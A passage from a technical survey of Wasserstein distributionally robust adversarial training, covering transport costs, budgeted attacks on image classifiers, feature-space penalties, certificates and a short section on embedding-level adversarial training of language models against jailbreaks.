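All these definitions keep the original label, so even the best classifier can have positive risk. If two inputs from different classes lie within $2\varepsilon$ of each other, the adversary can move both to the midpoint, where the classifier must get one of them wrong. For two equally common classes, the lowest achievable risk is half the largest fraction of each class that can be paired with the other in this way. If 30% can be paired, every classifier has a risk of at least 15%. Finding the largest fraction is an optimal-transport problem with a cost of 0 for pairs within $2\varepsilon$ and 1 for the rest. Pydi and Jog extend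 the result to classes that are not equally common.

### Losses that compare two inputs

Several popular variants of adversarial training don't fit the surrogate as it stands. One of them, TRADES, asks the model to give similar predictions before and after the perturbation. With $h_\theta(x)$ for the predicted class probabilities, it minimises the average of

$$\ell(\theta; (x_0, y_0)) + \beta \sup_{x:\, d(x, x_0) \le \varepsilon} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(h_\theta(x), h_\theta(x_0)\big),$$

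where the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. The adversary's gain depends on where the input came from as well as where it arrives, while the proof of the penalised equality requires a loss that depends only on the arrival.

Bui, Le and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Wasserstein Distributional Robustness Framework for Adversarial Training*, solve this by giving each data point a second copy of its input, so that the point becomes $(x_0, x_0, y_0)$. The adversary may move the first copy, but moving the second copy or changing the label has infinite transport cost. The original input therefore stays with the perturbed one, and the loss can include a comparison of the two. The same method covers MART, which gives more weight to points whose true label has a low predicted probability, although Bui and colleagues have to slightly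 change how MART generates its perturbed inputs.

They state the duality theorem with the condition that the cost is zero only for identical points, and attribute this to Blanchet and Murthy and to Sinha and colleagues. Sinha and colleagues do not require that condition. The zero-or-infinity cost would violate it, but assigning a positive cost to any nonzero distance within the radius satisfies it.

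### A soft ball

The infinite penalty beyond $\varepsilon$ rules out a move of $1.01\varepsilon$ but leaves a move of $0.99\varepsilon$ unpenalised. A soft ball instead puts a finite penalty on moves beyond $\varepsilon$. *Optimal Transport Regularized Divergences* (2023) describes the methods of Bui and colleagues as relaxing the hard limit to a soft penalty.

To see how such a cost behaves between a hard radius and a quadratic price, charge for the squared excess over the radius:

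$$c(x, x_0) = \max(0,\, d(x, x_0) - \varepsilon)^2.$$

Suppose the loss rises by $s$ per unit of distance. The adversary uses the whole free allowance and then continues until the extra penalty cancels the extra loss, which happens at distance $\varepsilon + s/(2\gamma)$. The surrogate exceeds the training loss by

$$s\varepsilon + \frac{s^2}{4\gamma}.$$

For small perturbations of a smooth loss, $s$ is the gradient norm at the data point. The first term is then the increase in loss derived earlier for a common radius, and the second is the increase derived for a penalty on squared distance. The second term becomes negligible when $\gamma$ is very large, and the first vanishes when $\varepsilon = 0$.

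The two logistic data points show the compromise.

| Cost | Move at margin 1 | Move at margin 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Hard radius 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Squared distance, $\gamma = 4.57$ | 0.40 | 0.03 |
| Squared excess over 0.4, $\gamma = 20$ | 0.50 | 0.44 |

Every input moves at least as far as under the hard radius, and the one with the steeper loss goes somewhat further.

Charging for plain distance at two rates gives a different soft ball:

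$$c(x, x_0) = \begin{cases} d(x, x_0) & \text{if } d(x, x_0) \le \varepsilon, \\ \varepsilon + \dfrac{d(x, x_0) - \varepsilon}{\tau} & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases} \qquad 0 < \tau < 1.$$

When the loss has constant slope $s$, the adversary now stays put if $s < \gamma$. If $s$ lies between $\gamma$ and $\gamma/\tau$, it moves exactly $\varepsilon$ and the surrogate adds $(s - \gamma)\varepsilon$ to the loss. If $s > \gamma/\tau$, it moves as far as the space allows, and the surrogate is infinite if the space is unbounded. As $\tau$ shrinks to zero, the outer rate $\gamma/\tau$ grows without limit and the penalty again becomes a hard constraint at radius $\varepsilon$.

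Neither the squared-excess penalty nor the plain-distance penalty makes the search easier the way a quadratic penalty does. The squared excess is flat inside the radius, and plain distance has no curvature along a straight line away from the data point. A network's loss can therefore still have several peaks within the radius at any $\gamma$.

Bui and colleagues report that their distributional versions are more robust than the standard methods on benchmark image datasets. A soft ball can produce training perturbations longer than $\varepsilon$, so a slightly larger hard radius might give part of the same gain.

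### Accuracy under an average budget

Robust accuracy at a fixed radius $\varepsilon$ is the share of data points whose predictions stay correct under every permitted move, or equivalently, the share whose distance to the nearest misclassified input exceeds $\varepsilon$. *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (Le, Dao and colleagues, 2025) studies Wasserstein robust accuracy, the counterpart for a distributional adversary. It is the lowest accuracy over all distributions within $p$-Wasserstein distance $\varepsilon$ of the data, with labels fixed.

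For finite $p$, all $n$ points share a perturbation allowance of $n\varepsilon^p$. Let $D_i$ be the distance from a correctly classified point to its nearest misclassified input. Moving the point there uses $D_i^p$ of the allowance. Each point adds the same amount to the error rate, so the adversary starts with the smallest $D_i$ and works outwards from the decision boundary until the allowance runs out. If too little is left to move the last point whole, the adversary splits its mass, as under the step loss earlier. Le and colleagues credit Ho-Nguyen and Wright with reducing the worst-case error rate to this fractional knapsack problem.

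Take five correctly classified points at distances 0.2, 0.5, 0.9, 1.1 and 2 from an error, with $\varepsilon = 0.6$.

| Adversary | Allowance | Points made wrong | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| $p = \infty$ | distance 0.6 for each point | 2 | 60% |
| $p = 2$ | squared distance 1.8 in total | 3, and 58% of a fourth | 28% |
| $p = 1$ | distance 3 in total | 4, and 15% of the fifth | 17% |

Most of the allowance under a fixed radius goes unused. The nearest point needs only 0.2 of its 0.6, and the three distant points cannot use theirs at all. An adversary that can share the allowance across points transfers the unused part to points slightly beyond the radius. *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks* (2023) therefore calls the distributional threat strictly stronger than the pointwise one for every finite $p$.

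### An attack that allocates the budget

For a neural network the distances $D_i$ are hard to compute, so Le and colleagues estimate them. Their attack works in two stages. The first looks for a nearby error around each correctly classified image:

1. Choose the rival labels with the highest scores (three for CIFAR-10, five for CIFAR-100 and ten for ImageNet).
2. For each rival, take up to 16 steps of length $\varepsilon/4$ in the direction that most increases the rival's score relative to the true label's score.
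3. When a step first produces an error, bisect eight times between the last correct input and the first wrong one.
4. Keep the closest error found for any rival.

The second stage solves a linear program that divides each image's mass between its original position and the errors found in the first stage, within the budget shared by all images. For $n$ images, the result needs at most $n + 1$ destinations. Since the first stage may miss closer errors, the attack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy.

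The tests covered 18 pretrained models on 10,000 test images from each CIFAR collection (small photographs in 10 or 100 classes) and 5,000 from ImageNet. Distances were measured in the max norm, with radius $\varepsilon = 8/255$ for CIFAR and $4/255$ for ImageNet. The table gives the lowest accuracy under any attack for one 18-layer network per dataset.

| Dataset | Unperturbed | Fixed radius | $p = 2$ | $p = 1$ |
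|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 84.59% | 55.54% | 25.19% | 12.89% |
| CIFAR-100 | 65.45% | 27.68% | 4.09% | 0.00% |
| ImageNet | 52.92% | 25.26% | 2.65% | 0.00% |

The low figures do not require very large perturbations. On CIFAR-10 with $p = 2$, the adversary causes the model to misclassify an extra 59% of the images. The squared distances must average at most $(8/255)^2$ over all images, so the root-mean-square distance for those 59% is at most about $10.4/255$. Much of the apparent robustness at a radius of $8/255$ therefore comes from images whose nearest error is only slightly beyond that radius. Someone who needs a strict visibility limit can still reasonably prefer the fixed-radius figure, because the pooled adversary exceeds that limit on many images.

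At $p = 2$, Le and colleagues also compare their method with the distributional attack from *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks*. This attack moves all of each image's mass to one perturbed version of that image.

| Dataset | Earlier attack | Earlier attack with reallocated mass | New search with reallocated mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 46.71% | 31.42% | 25.19% |
| CIFAR-100 | 14.52% | 8.14% | 4.09% |
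| ImageNet | 15.26% | 8.29% | 2.65% |

The version in the middle column could also use perturbations found at four times the budget and points refined by bisection, so that column does not isolate the effect of reallocation. In a separate test, bisection alone lowered mean accuracy by 3 to 20 percentage points across the attacks. Over all 18 models at $p = 2$, mean accuracy under the new search was 4 to 7 points lower than under the next best attack on each dataset.

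The advantage disappears at a fixed radius, where there is no common budget to divide. AutoAttack, a standard combination of attacks, was the strongest attack there, and reallocating mass changed accuracy by at most 0.06 points. AutoAttack took 104 minutes on the CIFAR-10 model, compared with four minutes for the new search.

### Spending the budget on points that are already wrong

Training uses cross-entropy because the error rate has no useful gradient, but an adversary that maximises cross-entropy may use a shared perturbation budget on points where it causes no new errors. For example, suppose a logistic model with $\lVert \theta \rVert = 1$ misclassifies one data point with margin −2 and correctly classifies another with margin 0.5. The budget limits the sum of the squared distances the two points move to 0.25, which is just enough to move the correctly classified point to the boundary.

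| What the adversary maximises | Move at margin −2 | Move at margin 0.5 | Increase in average loss | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 0 | 0.50 | 0.110 | 100% |
| Logistic loss | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.247 | 50% |

The logistic adversary uses 82% of its budget on the point that was already misclassified, because the loss is steeper there. Its perturbations exactly maximise the logistic loss within the budget but leave the error rate unchanged.

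With a fixed radius, the misclassified point cannot use up any of the perturbation allowed to the correctly classified one. With two classes, cross-entropy also rises whenever the margin falls, so the permitted move that maximises it crosses the decision boundary if any permitted move does. With three or more classes, the move that maximises cross-entropy can leave the point correctly classified even when another permitted move would cause an error. Suppose one permitted move gives the true label a probability of 40% and two rivals 30% each, while another gives the true label 45% and one rival 50%. The first has the higher cross-entropy (0.916 against 0.799), but only the second causes an error. Le and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Robey and colleagues that maximising cross-entropy can miss an existing error in this way.

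Le and colleagues' own theorems concern the ranking of models. Worst-case loss and robust error rank all models alike, for every sample and radius, only if the loss is a positive multiple of the error indicator plus a constant for each label. Cross-entropy does not have this form, and it can rank models differently from error even without perturbation. With two classes, a wrong prediction can have a loss only just above $\log 2 \approx 0.693$. A model that is narrowly wrong on 99 points, with loss 0.694 on each, and confidently right on one has an average loss of 0.687. A model that is narrowly right on all 100, with loss 0.692 on each, has a higher average loss. Le and colleagues prove that equally extreme reversals exist at every positive radius and every order $p$.

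Those reversals involve specially constructed models, and there is less evidence from real networks. On the full CIFAR-10 test set, one pretrained model had both higher robust accuracy and higher worst-case cross-entropy than the comparison network at $p = 1$, $2$ and $\infty$. The paper's more dramatic examples each use a single image, selected so that the two measures disagree.

A low worst-case cross-entropy still guarantees a low worst-case error rate. Every misclassified example has a cross-entropy of at least $\log 2 \approx 0.693$, so under any distribution the error rate is at most the expected cross-entropy divided by 0.693. If the worst-case value is 0.1, no adversary within the budget can push the error rate above about 14%.

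## Distance in a learned feature space

The penalties so far depend on how far an input moves in its raw coordinates, which for images can be a poor guide to how much the content has changed. A photographed house number differs from a scanned digit in nearly every pixel, yet both may show a 7. *Generalizing to Unseen Domains via Adversarial Data Augmentation* (Volpi, Namkoong and colleagues, 2018) instead penalises movement in the network's last hidden layer. The goal is for a model trained on one kind of data, called the source domain, to work on other kinds it has never seen.

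### The surrogate in features

Let $g(x)$ be the output of the last hidden layer for an image $x$, known as its features. The final layer has a weight vector $v_j$ for each class $j$ and converts the scores $v_j \cdot g(x)$ into class probabilities $p_j$. The transport cost is half the squared distance between features, and infinite for a label change. The surrogate is

$$\phi_\gamma(\theta; (x_0, y_0)) = \sup_{x} \left\{\ell(\theta; (x, y_0)) - \frac{\gamma}{2} \lVert g(x) - g(x_0) \rVert^2\right\}.$$

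The loss depends on the image only through its features. If some image produces every possible feature vector, the adversary can therefore choose the features $z$ directly, and the problem becomes multi-class logistic regression with squared-distance cost. The earlier estimate for small perturbations then gives

$$\phi_\gamma \approx \ell(\theta; (x_0, y_0)) + \frac{1}{2\gamma} \Big\lVert v_{y_0} - \sum_j p_j v_j \Big\rVert^2.$$

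The paper's theorem has $1/\gamma$, but its proof gives $1/(2\gamma)$. Volpi and colleagues interpret the added term as a regulariser that pulls the average of the class weight vectors, weighted by predicted probability, towards the true class's weight vector. The term is close to zero when a prediction is confident and correct.

The assumption about reachable features is strong. A hidden layer of ReLUs violates it, because its outputs are never negative. Where the assumption holds, the surrogate doesn't depend on how sensitive the features are to pixels. A network whose features change sharply when one pixel changes can have the same surrogate value as a much steadier network, so a low value is no evidence of robustness to small pixel attacks.

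### Large pixel changes at a small price

Suppose the feature map averages the three colour channels of each pixel. Changing a grey pixel from $(0.5, 0.5, 0.5)$ to the orange $(1, 0.5, 0)$ leaves the average at 0.5, so the distance in feature space is zero. Making this change to all 1,024 pixels of a 32 × 32 image moves the image by a Euclidean distance of 22.6 in pixel space.

A pixel change that leaves the features unchanged has no penalty, but it does no damage either, because the final layer receives the same features as before. The adversary gains from pixel changes that shift the features slightly. If the features move by 0.01 per unit of pixel distance, a pixel change of length 10 moves them by only 0.1. The penalty on squared feature distance is then 10,000 times smaller than a penalty on squared pixel distance with the same coefficient.

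Gradient ascent uses only part of this freedom, because pixel changes that leave the features unchanged do not affect the objective. With the averaging map, for example, the search would never add colour to a grey image. With any linear map, if the search starts at the original image and converges, it finds the smallest pixel change that produces the best features. The result is less predictable with nonlinear maps, but *Learning to Learn Single Domain Generalization* (2020) also criticises the feature penalty for severely limiting how far the images move.

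The search for the worst-case perturbation also has a weaker guarantee. If the penalty is half the squared feature distance multiplied by a weight larger than the loss's smoothness constant in $z$, the objective is concave in feature space and has a single maximum. It stays concave in the pixels if the feature map is linear, but a nonlinear map can create several local maxima there, however large the weight.

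### Making the images and adding them

Volpi and colleagues do not recompute the worst case at every training step, as Sinha and colleagues do. They generate perturbed images in a few rounds and keep them:

1. Train the network on the current dataset for 100 steps in the ordinary way.
2. Draw as many images from the dataset as the original sample had. From each one, take 15 gradient ascent steps on the loss minus the feature penalty.
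3. Add the perturbed images to the dataset with their original labels.
4. After $K$ such rounds, continue ordinary training on the enlarged dataset.

This procedure only loosely follows the surrogate. The network keeps training on the unperturbed images, and the perturbed ones were chosen against an earlier version of it. Later rounds can also start from images that earlier rounds have already moved, and the penalty applies only to the new movement. With a fixed feature map, four successive moves of length 1 in the same direction would have a total transport cost of 2, whereas a single move of length 4 would have a transport cost of 8. Several rounds can therefore reach images that the same penalty coefficient would rule out in a single round.

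### Results on digits

The training set was 10,000 MNIST images. The test sets were SVHN (photographed house numbers), MNIST-M (MNIST digits blended with photographs), SYN (computer-generated digits) and USPS (scanned postal digits). The table gives accuracy averaged over repeated runs.

| Test set | Ordinary training | One round, $\gamma = 1$ | Four rounds, $\gamma = 1$ | Four rounds, range over all $\gamma$ |
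|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 28.3% | 28.4% | 33.5% | 30.4–34.6% |
| MNIST-M | 54.8% | 55.7% | 58.4% | 56.7–60.1% |
| SYN | 40.6% | 41.8% | 44.1% | 41.8–45.0% |
| USPS | 78.9% | 77.8% | 76.8% | 76.3–78.4% |

Four rounds at $\gamma = 1$ gained 3.5 to 5.2 percentage points on the three less familiar domains and lost 2.1 on USPS. Volpi and colleagues attribute the loss to USPS being similar to MNIST, since a worst-case method trains the model for more distant domains. After one round, the gains were well within the spread between runs, typically one to three points.

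The last column covers eleven values of the penalty $\gamma$, from $10^{-6}$ to $10^4$. Volpi and colleagues welcome the method's insensitivity to $\gamma$, because tuning it by cross-validation would require data from the target domain. But in theory, the adversary's perturbations should shrink roughly in proportion to $1/\gamma$ when $\gamma$ is large. If a ten-billion-fold change in $\gamma$ barely matters, something else probably limits the adversary. When $\gamma$ is small, that limit may be the 15-step search.

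Volpi and colleagues also compared a penalty on feature distance with a penalty on pixel distance, using one round and $\gamma = 10^4$ for both, and the feature penalty did better on unseen domains. However, the two distances have different units, so the same $\gamma$ does not penalise them equally. At $\gamma = 10^4$, an exact pixel adversary would move an image by at most 0.0005 if the loss had Lipschitz constant 5. A fair test would tune $\gamma$ separately for each distance or match the sizes of the perturbations.

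To avoid choosing one penalty coefficient, they trained seven models with coefficients from $10^{-6}$ to 1 and used the model with the highest confidence on each test image. This raised accuracy further on the less familiar domains but again not on USPS.

In a second experiment, the network labelled every pixel of simulated street scenes and was scored by the average overlap between predicted and true regions. The method raised the average score from 11.7% to 20.5% when the network was trained on night-time highway images and tested in a simulated New York, but lowered it from 15.8% to 13.5% when the network was trained on spring images of that city and tested on the highway.

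Later methods did considerably better on the same digit test sets. *AdvST* (2023), which builds on standard image augmentations, reports a gain of up to 25.5% in average accuracy over Volpi and colleagues' method and a variant of it.

### When training changes the cost

The feature map is part of the model, so every update to the model also changes the adversary's penalty for a given perturbation. The duality theorem still applies because it holds the parameters fixed, but a problem arises when training minimises the surrogate over those parameters.

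Take the earlier logistic classifier with $w = (3, -4)$ and write it as a two-layer network with features $g(x) = ax$ and final weights $w/a$. The predictions are the same for every $a > 0$, but the transport cost is $\tfrac12 a^2 \lVert x - x_0 \rVert^2$. For the input with margin 1 and $\gamma = 9.14$:

| Feature scale $a$ | Loss before perturbation | Distance the input moves | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
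| 1 | 0.313 | 0.40 | 0.582 |
| 2 | 0.313 | 0.043 | 0.342 |

Doubling the features cuts the surrogate's excess over the training loss by nearly 90% without making the classifier any more robust. A ReLU network can do the same by scaling up its last hidden layer and scaling down its final weights. A fixed budget doesn't prevent this, because a budget that lets the whole input move by 0.4 when $a = 1$ allows only 0.2 when $a = 2$.

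The gradient contains this incentive explicitly. If $x^*$ is the worst-case image, the envelope argument gives

$$\nabla_\theta \phi_\gamma = \nabla_\theta \ell(\theta; (x^*, y_0)) - \gamma\, \nabla_\theta c_\theta\big((x^*, y_0), (x_0, y_0)\big).$$

Volpi and colleagues state only the first term, which is the whole gradient when the cost is fixed. Changing $a$ leaves the loss at $x^*$ unchanged, so only the second term rewards rescaling. Omitting that term removes the direct incentive to inflate the features, but the update is then no longer a descent step on the surrogate. The feature scale can still drift during ordinary training, so $\gamma = 1$ may correspond to a different adversary in the fourth round than in the first.

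The same problem arises when a radius limits the perturbation. Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, perturb word embeddings, the vectors that represent words inside a network. They note that a model could make any bounded perturbation insignificant by learning very large embeddings, so they rescale the embeddings to mean 0 and variance 1 across the vocabulary, weighted by word frequency.

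Another remedy is to measure distance with a separate, frozen network. This helps because a move that has zero distance under the frozen features can now raise the loss. Suppose the frozen map ignores the second input of the logistic classifier, which ranges from 0 to 1. The adversary can move the input from $(1, 0.5)$ to $(1, 1)$ without penalty, so the surrogate is at least 1.313 at every penalty weight. To lower it, the model has to rely less on the second input. Likewise, with a frozen map that ignores colour, the model would have to learn not to depend on colour. The choice of frozen map matters a great deal, because ignoring a feature that determines the label would force the model to discard useful information.

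*Loss-aware distributionally robust optimization via trainable optimal transport ambiguity sets* (2025) trains the transport cost in an upper-level problem, separate from the problem that chooses the decision.

### Confining the perturbation to a patch

Infinite costs can fix more than labels. Sinha and colleagues mention an adversary who may alter only a small region of an image. For a set $S$ of permitted coordinates, the cost is

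$$c(x, x_0) = \begin{cases} \lVert x - x_0 \rVert^2 & \text{if } x \text{ and } x_0 \text{ agree outside } S, \\ \infty & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The supremum then covers only perturbations inside the region:

$$\phi_\gamma(\theta; (x_0, y_0)) = \sup_{u:\; u_j = 0 \text{ for } j \notin S} \left\{\ell(\theta; (x_0 + u, y_0)) - \gamma \lVert u \rVert^2\right\}.$$

The only change to gradient ascent is to set the gradient to zero outside $S$. For small perturbations, the surrogate adds $\lVert g_S \rVert^2/(4\gamma)$ to the loss, where $g_S$ is the part of the loss gradient inside $S$.

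If the adversary may change only the first feature of the logistic example, the weight vector's effective length falls from 5 to 3. At $\gamma = 4.57$ the input moves by 0.11 instead of 0.40, and the surrogate falls from 0.582 to 0.358. The search also becomes easier because only curvature along that feature matters, which lowers the penalty coefficient needed for a single peak from 3.125 to 1.125.

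A physical sticker can be modelled with a different cost, which is zero for any legal pixel values inside the patch and infinite for changes elsewhere. As with a fixed radius, $\gamma$ then has no effect. If the sticker can go anywhere, the cost is zero whenever all the changed pixels fit inside some patch of the given size, and the surrogate is the maximum of the surrogates for each position. A 5 × 5 patch has 576 possible positions in a 28 × 28 image.

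Each image still has its own supremum, and the worst position may differ from one image to the next. If the adversary must use the same position on every image, the problem no longer separates into one supremum per image.

### Costs that tie samples together

Some changes affect many data points at once. For example, measuring gene activity in batches may shift every sample in a batch by the same amount. *Group-Structured Adversarial Training* (Farnia, Aghazadeh and colleagues, 2021) models such changes with a cost $c_m$ for moving a group of $m$ samples together. It proposes three structures, each combined with a penalty on the squared lengths of the $\delta_i$, where $\delta_i$ is the perturbation of sample $i$.

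| Group cost | Structure it favours |
|---|---|
| Infinite unless all $\delta_i$ are equal | One perturbation for the whole group |
| For each feature, the Euclidean length of its changes across the group, summed over features | Changes to the same few features in every sample |
| Nuclear norm (sum of singular values) of the matrix of perturbations | Combinations of a few common perturbations |

For two samples, the second cost, without the squared penalty, is $\sqrt2 \approx 1.41$ when the same feature changes by 1 in both, but 2 when a different feature changes by 1 in each. This cost cannot be written as a sum of separate costs for the two samples, because the cost of perturbing one depends on how the other is perturbed.

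The proof that splits the penalised problem relies on the freedom to send each point's mass anywhere without affecting the cost of moving the rest. Here that freedom exists only between groups. With labels fixed, Farnia and colleagues show that the adversary's value equals

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sup_{\delta_1, \dots, \delta_m} \left\{\frac1m \sum_{i=1}^m \ell(\theta; (x_i + \delta_i, y_i)) - \frac{\gamma}{m}\, c_m(\delta_1, \dots, \delta_m)\right\}\right],$$

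where the expectation is over groups of $m$ independent draws from the training sample. There is one joint supremum per group. If $c_m$ were a sum of separate costs, it would split again into the usual surrogates.

The theorem requires a group cost that does not depend on the order of the samples. The definition of the group transport cost requires all $m$ perturbed samples to have the same distribution. This does not restrict the adversary further, because shuffling each group at random equalises the distributions without changing the average loss or the cost.

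The adversary is weaker when it must apply the same perturbation to every data point. For small perturbations with penalty $\gamma \lVert \delta_i \rVert^2$, separate perturbations increase the average loss by the mean of the squared gradient norms, and a shared one increases it by the squared norm of the mean gradient, both divided by $4\gamma$. For the two logistic data points, whose gradients have lengths 1.34 and 0.24 and point the same way, the numerators are 0.93 and 0.63. If the gradients pointed in opposite directions, the second numerator would fall to 0.31, because a shift that raised the loss at one point would lower it at the other.

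Training treats each random batch of 200 samples as a group. The inner search alternates between a gradient step on the loss minus the squared penalty and a step that imposes the structure. For a common perturbation, the second step averages the perturbations, with a correction carried over from earlier steps. For the other two structures, it shrinks each feature's changes or each singular value towards zero. The convergence proof still requires a smooth loss and a steep enough squared penalty.

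When Farnia and colleagues attacked every test image with the same perturbation, their method reached 97.6% accuracy on MNIST and 75.2% on CIFAR-10. Projected-gradient training reached 96.8% and 74.5%, so the gain was under one percentage point on both. Each iteration of their method took up to 1.65 times as long.

They used the adversary to find influential features in genetic data. A network trained on the 100 features the adversary targeted most predicted a person's continent of origin with 94.5% accuracy, compared with 92.0% for 107 features chosen by the lasso. They also trained a cancer classifier against low-rank perturbations and expect it to handle batch effects better, but they tested it on perturbations they had constructed, not on samples from a new batch.

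### Embeddings and activations in language models

Text consists of discrete tokens, which an adversary can't change by small amounts. Recent robust training for language models therefore often perturbs the model's internal vectors. The methods below constrain the perturbation to a radius rather than penalising its size.

*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (Fu and Wang, 2026) studies training against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model comply with harmful requests. The adversary adds a vector $\delta_i$ with $\lVert \delta_i \rVert_2 \le \epsilon$ to the embedding of each prompt token. The transport cost is thus zero if every token stays within this radius and infinite otherwise. Because the limit applies per token, the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation can reach $\epsilon\sqrt{T}$ for a prompt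 of $T$ tokens.

In this training, the adversary maximises the probability of a harmful response, but the training loss also includes the probability of a safe one. The perturbation that makes a harmful response most likely need not maximise the whole loss, so this training is not quite a surrogate problem.

A perturbed embedding generally corresponds to no real token, so Miyato and colleagues presented their method only as a regulariser and not as a defence. Fu and Wang try to explain why such training can still protect against attacks that use real prompts. For a simplified linear transformer, they prove that an upper bound on the error under attack falls as the training radius grows. The bound also depends on the singular values of the embedding matrix, which should be neither too large nor too small, so they add the variance of those values to the training loss. Multiplying all embeddings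 by 10 would multiply this variance by 100, so the new term also discourages the rescaling that Miyato and colleagues warned about. In tests on six language models and six attacks, they report a better balance between robustness and usefulness with the term than without it.

Latent adversarial training perturbs activations deeper in the network. The version in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) limits the perturbation's Euclidean norm to 6.0 and applies it at the embedding layer and at layers 8, 16 and 24. The adversary maximises the loss on a harmless response minus the loss on a harmful one, and training minimises the same quantity. This objective fits the surrogate, with the zero-or-infinity cost applied to activations.

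*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) uses a radius of 2.0 at four depths in each of three models. The effect of a radius depends on how long the activations are, so 2.0 is not necessarily stricter than 6.0. Both papers also train small additions to the network's weights, which could lengthen the activations and weaken the adversary at a fixed radius.

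## Neural networks under weak penalties

Gradient ascent is guaranteed to find the penalised supremum only when $\gamma$ exceeds $L/2$, where $L$ bounds how fast the loss's input gradient can change. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues object that for a neural network, such a large $\gamma$ leaves the adversary almost powerless. For a network with Lipschitz constant $K = 5$, as in the logistic example, but $L = 1{,}000$, no input could move by more than $K/L = 0.005$, and the surrogate would exceed the training loss by less than 0.0125, so robust training would hardly differ from ordinary training. They argue that when the penalty is weak enough for the adversary to matter, the objective always has more than one peak.

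Their evidence mostly concerns what anyone can verify. Computing a network's Lipschitz constant is already NP-hard, and upper bounds for AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, reach about a million. Bounding $L$ is generally no easier, so nobody can check the threshold for a large network. The actual curvature could still be much smaller than the bounds. The objection also matters less for small perturbations, where Sinha and colleagues' digit classifier became more robust and the objective was strongly concave at nearly all training points.

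### What a failed search does to a certificate

The duality theorem does not need concavity, but an ascent that stops at a lower peak underestimates the supremum. Let $T$ be the map from each data point to the place where the search stops. Its adversarial error is the average shortfall:

$$\varepsilon(\theta, T) = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \phi_\gamma(\theta; z_i) - \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \left\{\ell(\theta; T(z_i)) - \gamma \lVert T(z_i) - z_i \rVert^2\right\} \ge 0.$$

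A certificate computed from $T$ is too low by exactly this amount, which is unknown because the true suprema are unknown.

In the earlier example with loss $\max(0, x)$ and a data point at $-0.01$, gradient ascent never moves, so the computed surrogate is 0 for every $\gamma$. With a budget of 0.01 and $\gamma = 5$, the certificate is therefore $5 \cdot 0.01 = 0.05$, but an adversary can move the point by 0.1 and cause a loss of 0.09. Minimising over $\gamma$ makes this worse, because it favours the penalty weights at which the search falls furthest short. The computed surrogate gives a minimum of 0, at $\gamma = 0$, instead of the correct value of 0.09 that the true surrogate gives.

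A known Lipschitz constant $K$ gives a valid bound without a search. The surrogate exceeds the training loss by at most $K^2/(4\gamma)$, so minimising over $\gamma$ bounds the worst-case loss by the average training loss plus $K\sqrt\rho$. Here that is 0.1, close to the true value. For a deep network, the available values of $K$ are usually too large for the bound to be useful.

The later statistical guarantees also concern exact worst-case losses. The exact value in Le and Malick's theorem cannot fall below the expected loss on new data, but a computed value that is too low may. Imperfect training raises the computed value of the quantity that Birrell and Shen study, and an imperfect adversary lowers it, so the result can be too high or too low.

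Even when the search fails, the adversary could produce the perturbed points it returns, so their average loss is a lower bound on the worst case at the budget they use. This bound can show that a model is fragile, but not that it is robust.

Training also suffers. Suppose that the loss is convex in $\theta$, with gradients no longer than $K_\theta$, and that training starts at distance $D$ from the best parameters. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues show that after $H$ suitably sized steps, the average of the parameters has a penalised worst-case value within

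$$\frac{K_\theta D}{\sqrt H} + \frac1H \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \varepsilon(\theta_t, T_t)$$

of the best achievable. More steps shrink the first term but not the second. Sinha and colleagues' bound had a similar second term, divided by $2\gamma - L$, so it has no meaning below the threshold. The new bound holds at every $\gamma$, but neural networks do not satisfy its convexity condition.

### One map for all data points

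The average surrogate is also the value of a single search over maps:

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \phi_\gamma(\theta; z_i) = \max_{T} \; \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \left\{\ell(\theta; T(z_i)) - \gamma \lVert T(z_i) - z_i \rVert^2\right\}.$$

The best map is the worst-case map $T_\gamma$, which solves a separate problem for each data point. These problems share the same loss and differ only in the point from which the penalty measures distance, so a good destination for one data point may also be good for its neighbour.

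The shared loss gives the best map a property called cyclical monotonicity: no reassignment of the destinations among the data points lowers the total squared distance. To prove it, let $\sigma$ be any permutation of the data points. Each point prefers its own destination to the one that $\sigma$ would give it:

$$\ell(\theta; T_\gamma(z_i)) - \gamma \lVert T_\gamma(z_i) - z_i \rVert^2 \;\ge\; \ell(\theta; T_\gamma(z_{\sigma(i)})) - \gamma \lVert T_\gamma(z_{\sigma(i)}) - z_i \rVert^2.$$

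Now add these inequalities over all $i$. Both sides contain the same losses in a different order, so the losses cancel, leaving

$$\sum_i \lVert T_\gamma(z_i) - z_i \rVert^2 \le \sum_i \lVert T_\gamma(z_{\sigma(i)}) - z_i \rVert^2.$$

For two points, this is equivalent to $(T_\gamma(z_1) - T_\gamma(z_2)) \cdot (z_1 - z_2) \ge 0$. In one dimension, it means the map never reverses the order of the data.

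The cancellation requires every point to have the same loss at a given destination, but with fixed labels this holds only for points in the same class. For example, in logistic regression with one feature, weight 1 and $\gamma = 0.5$, the best adversary moves a positive example from 0.1 to $-0.53$ and a negative one from 0 to $0.66$, which reverses their order. Swapping the destinations would shorten both moves but also lower both losses. A map that treats all classes alike can therefore exclude the best adversary.

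### Wasted transport

The Monge gap measures how far a map is from cyclical monotonicity. If $P_T$ is the distribution of the destinations, the gap is the squared distance that the map uses beyond what it needs to produce $P_T$:

$$\mathcal{M}(T) = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \lVert T(z_i) - z_i \rVert^2 - W_c(P_T, \hat P).$$

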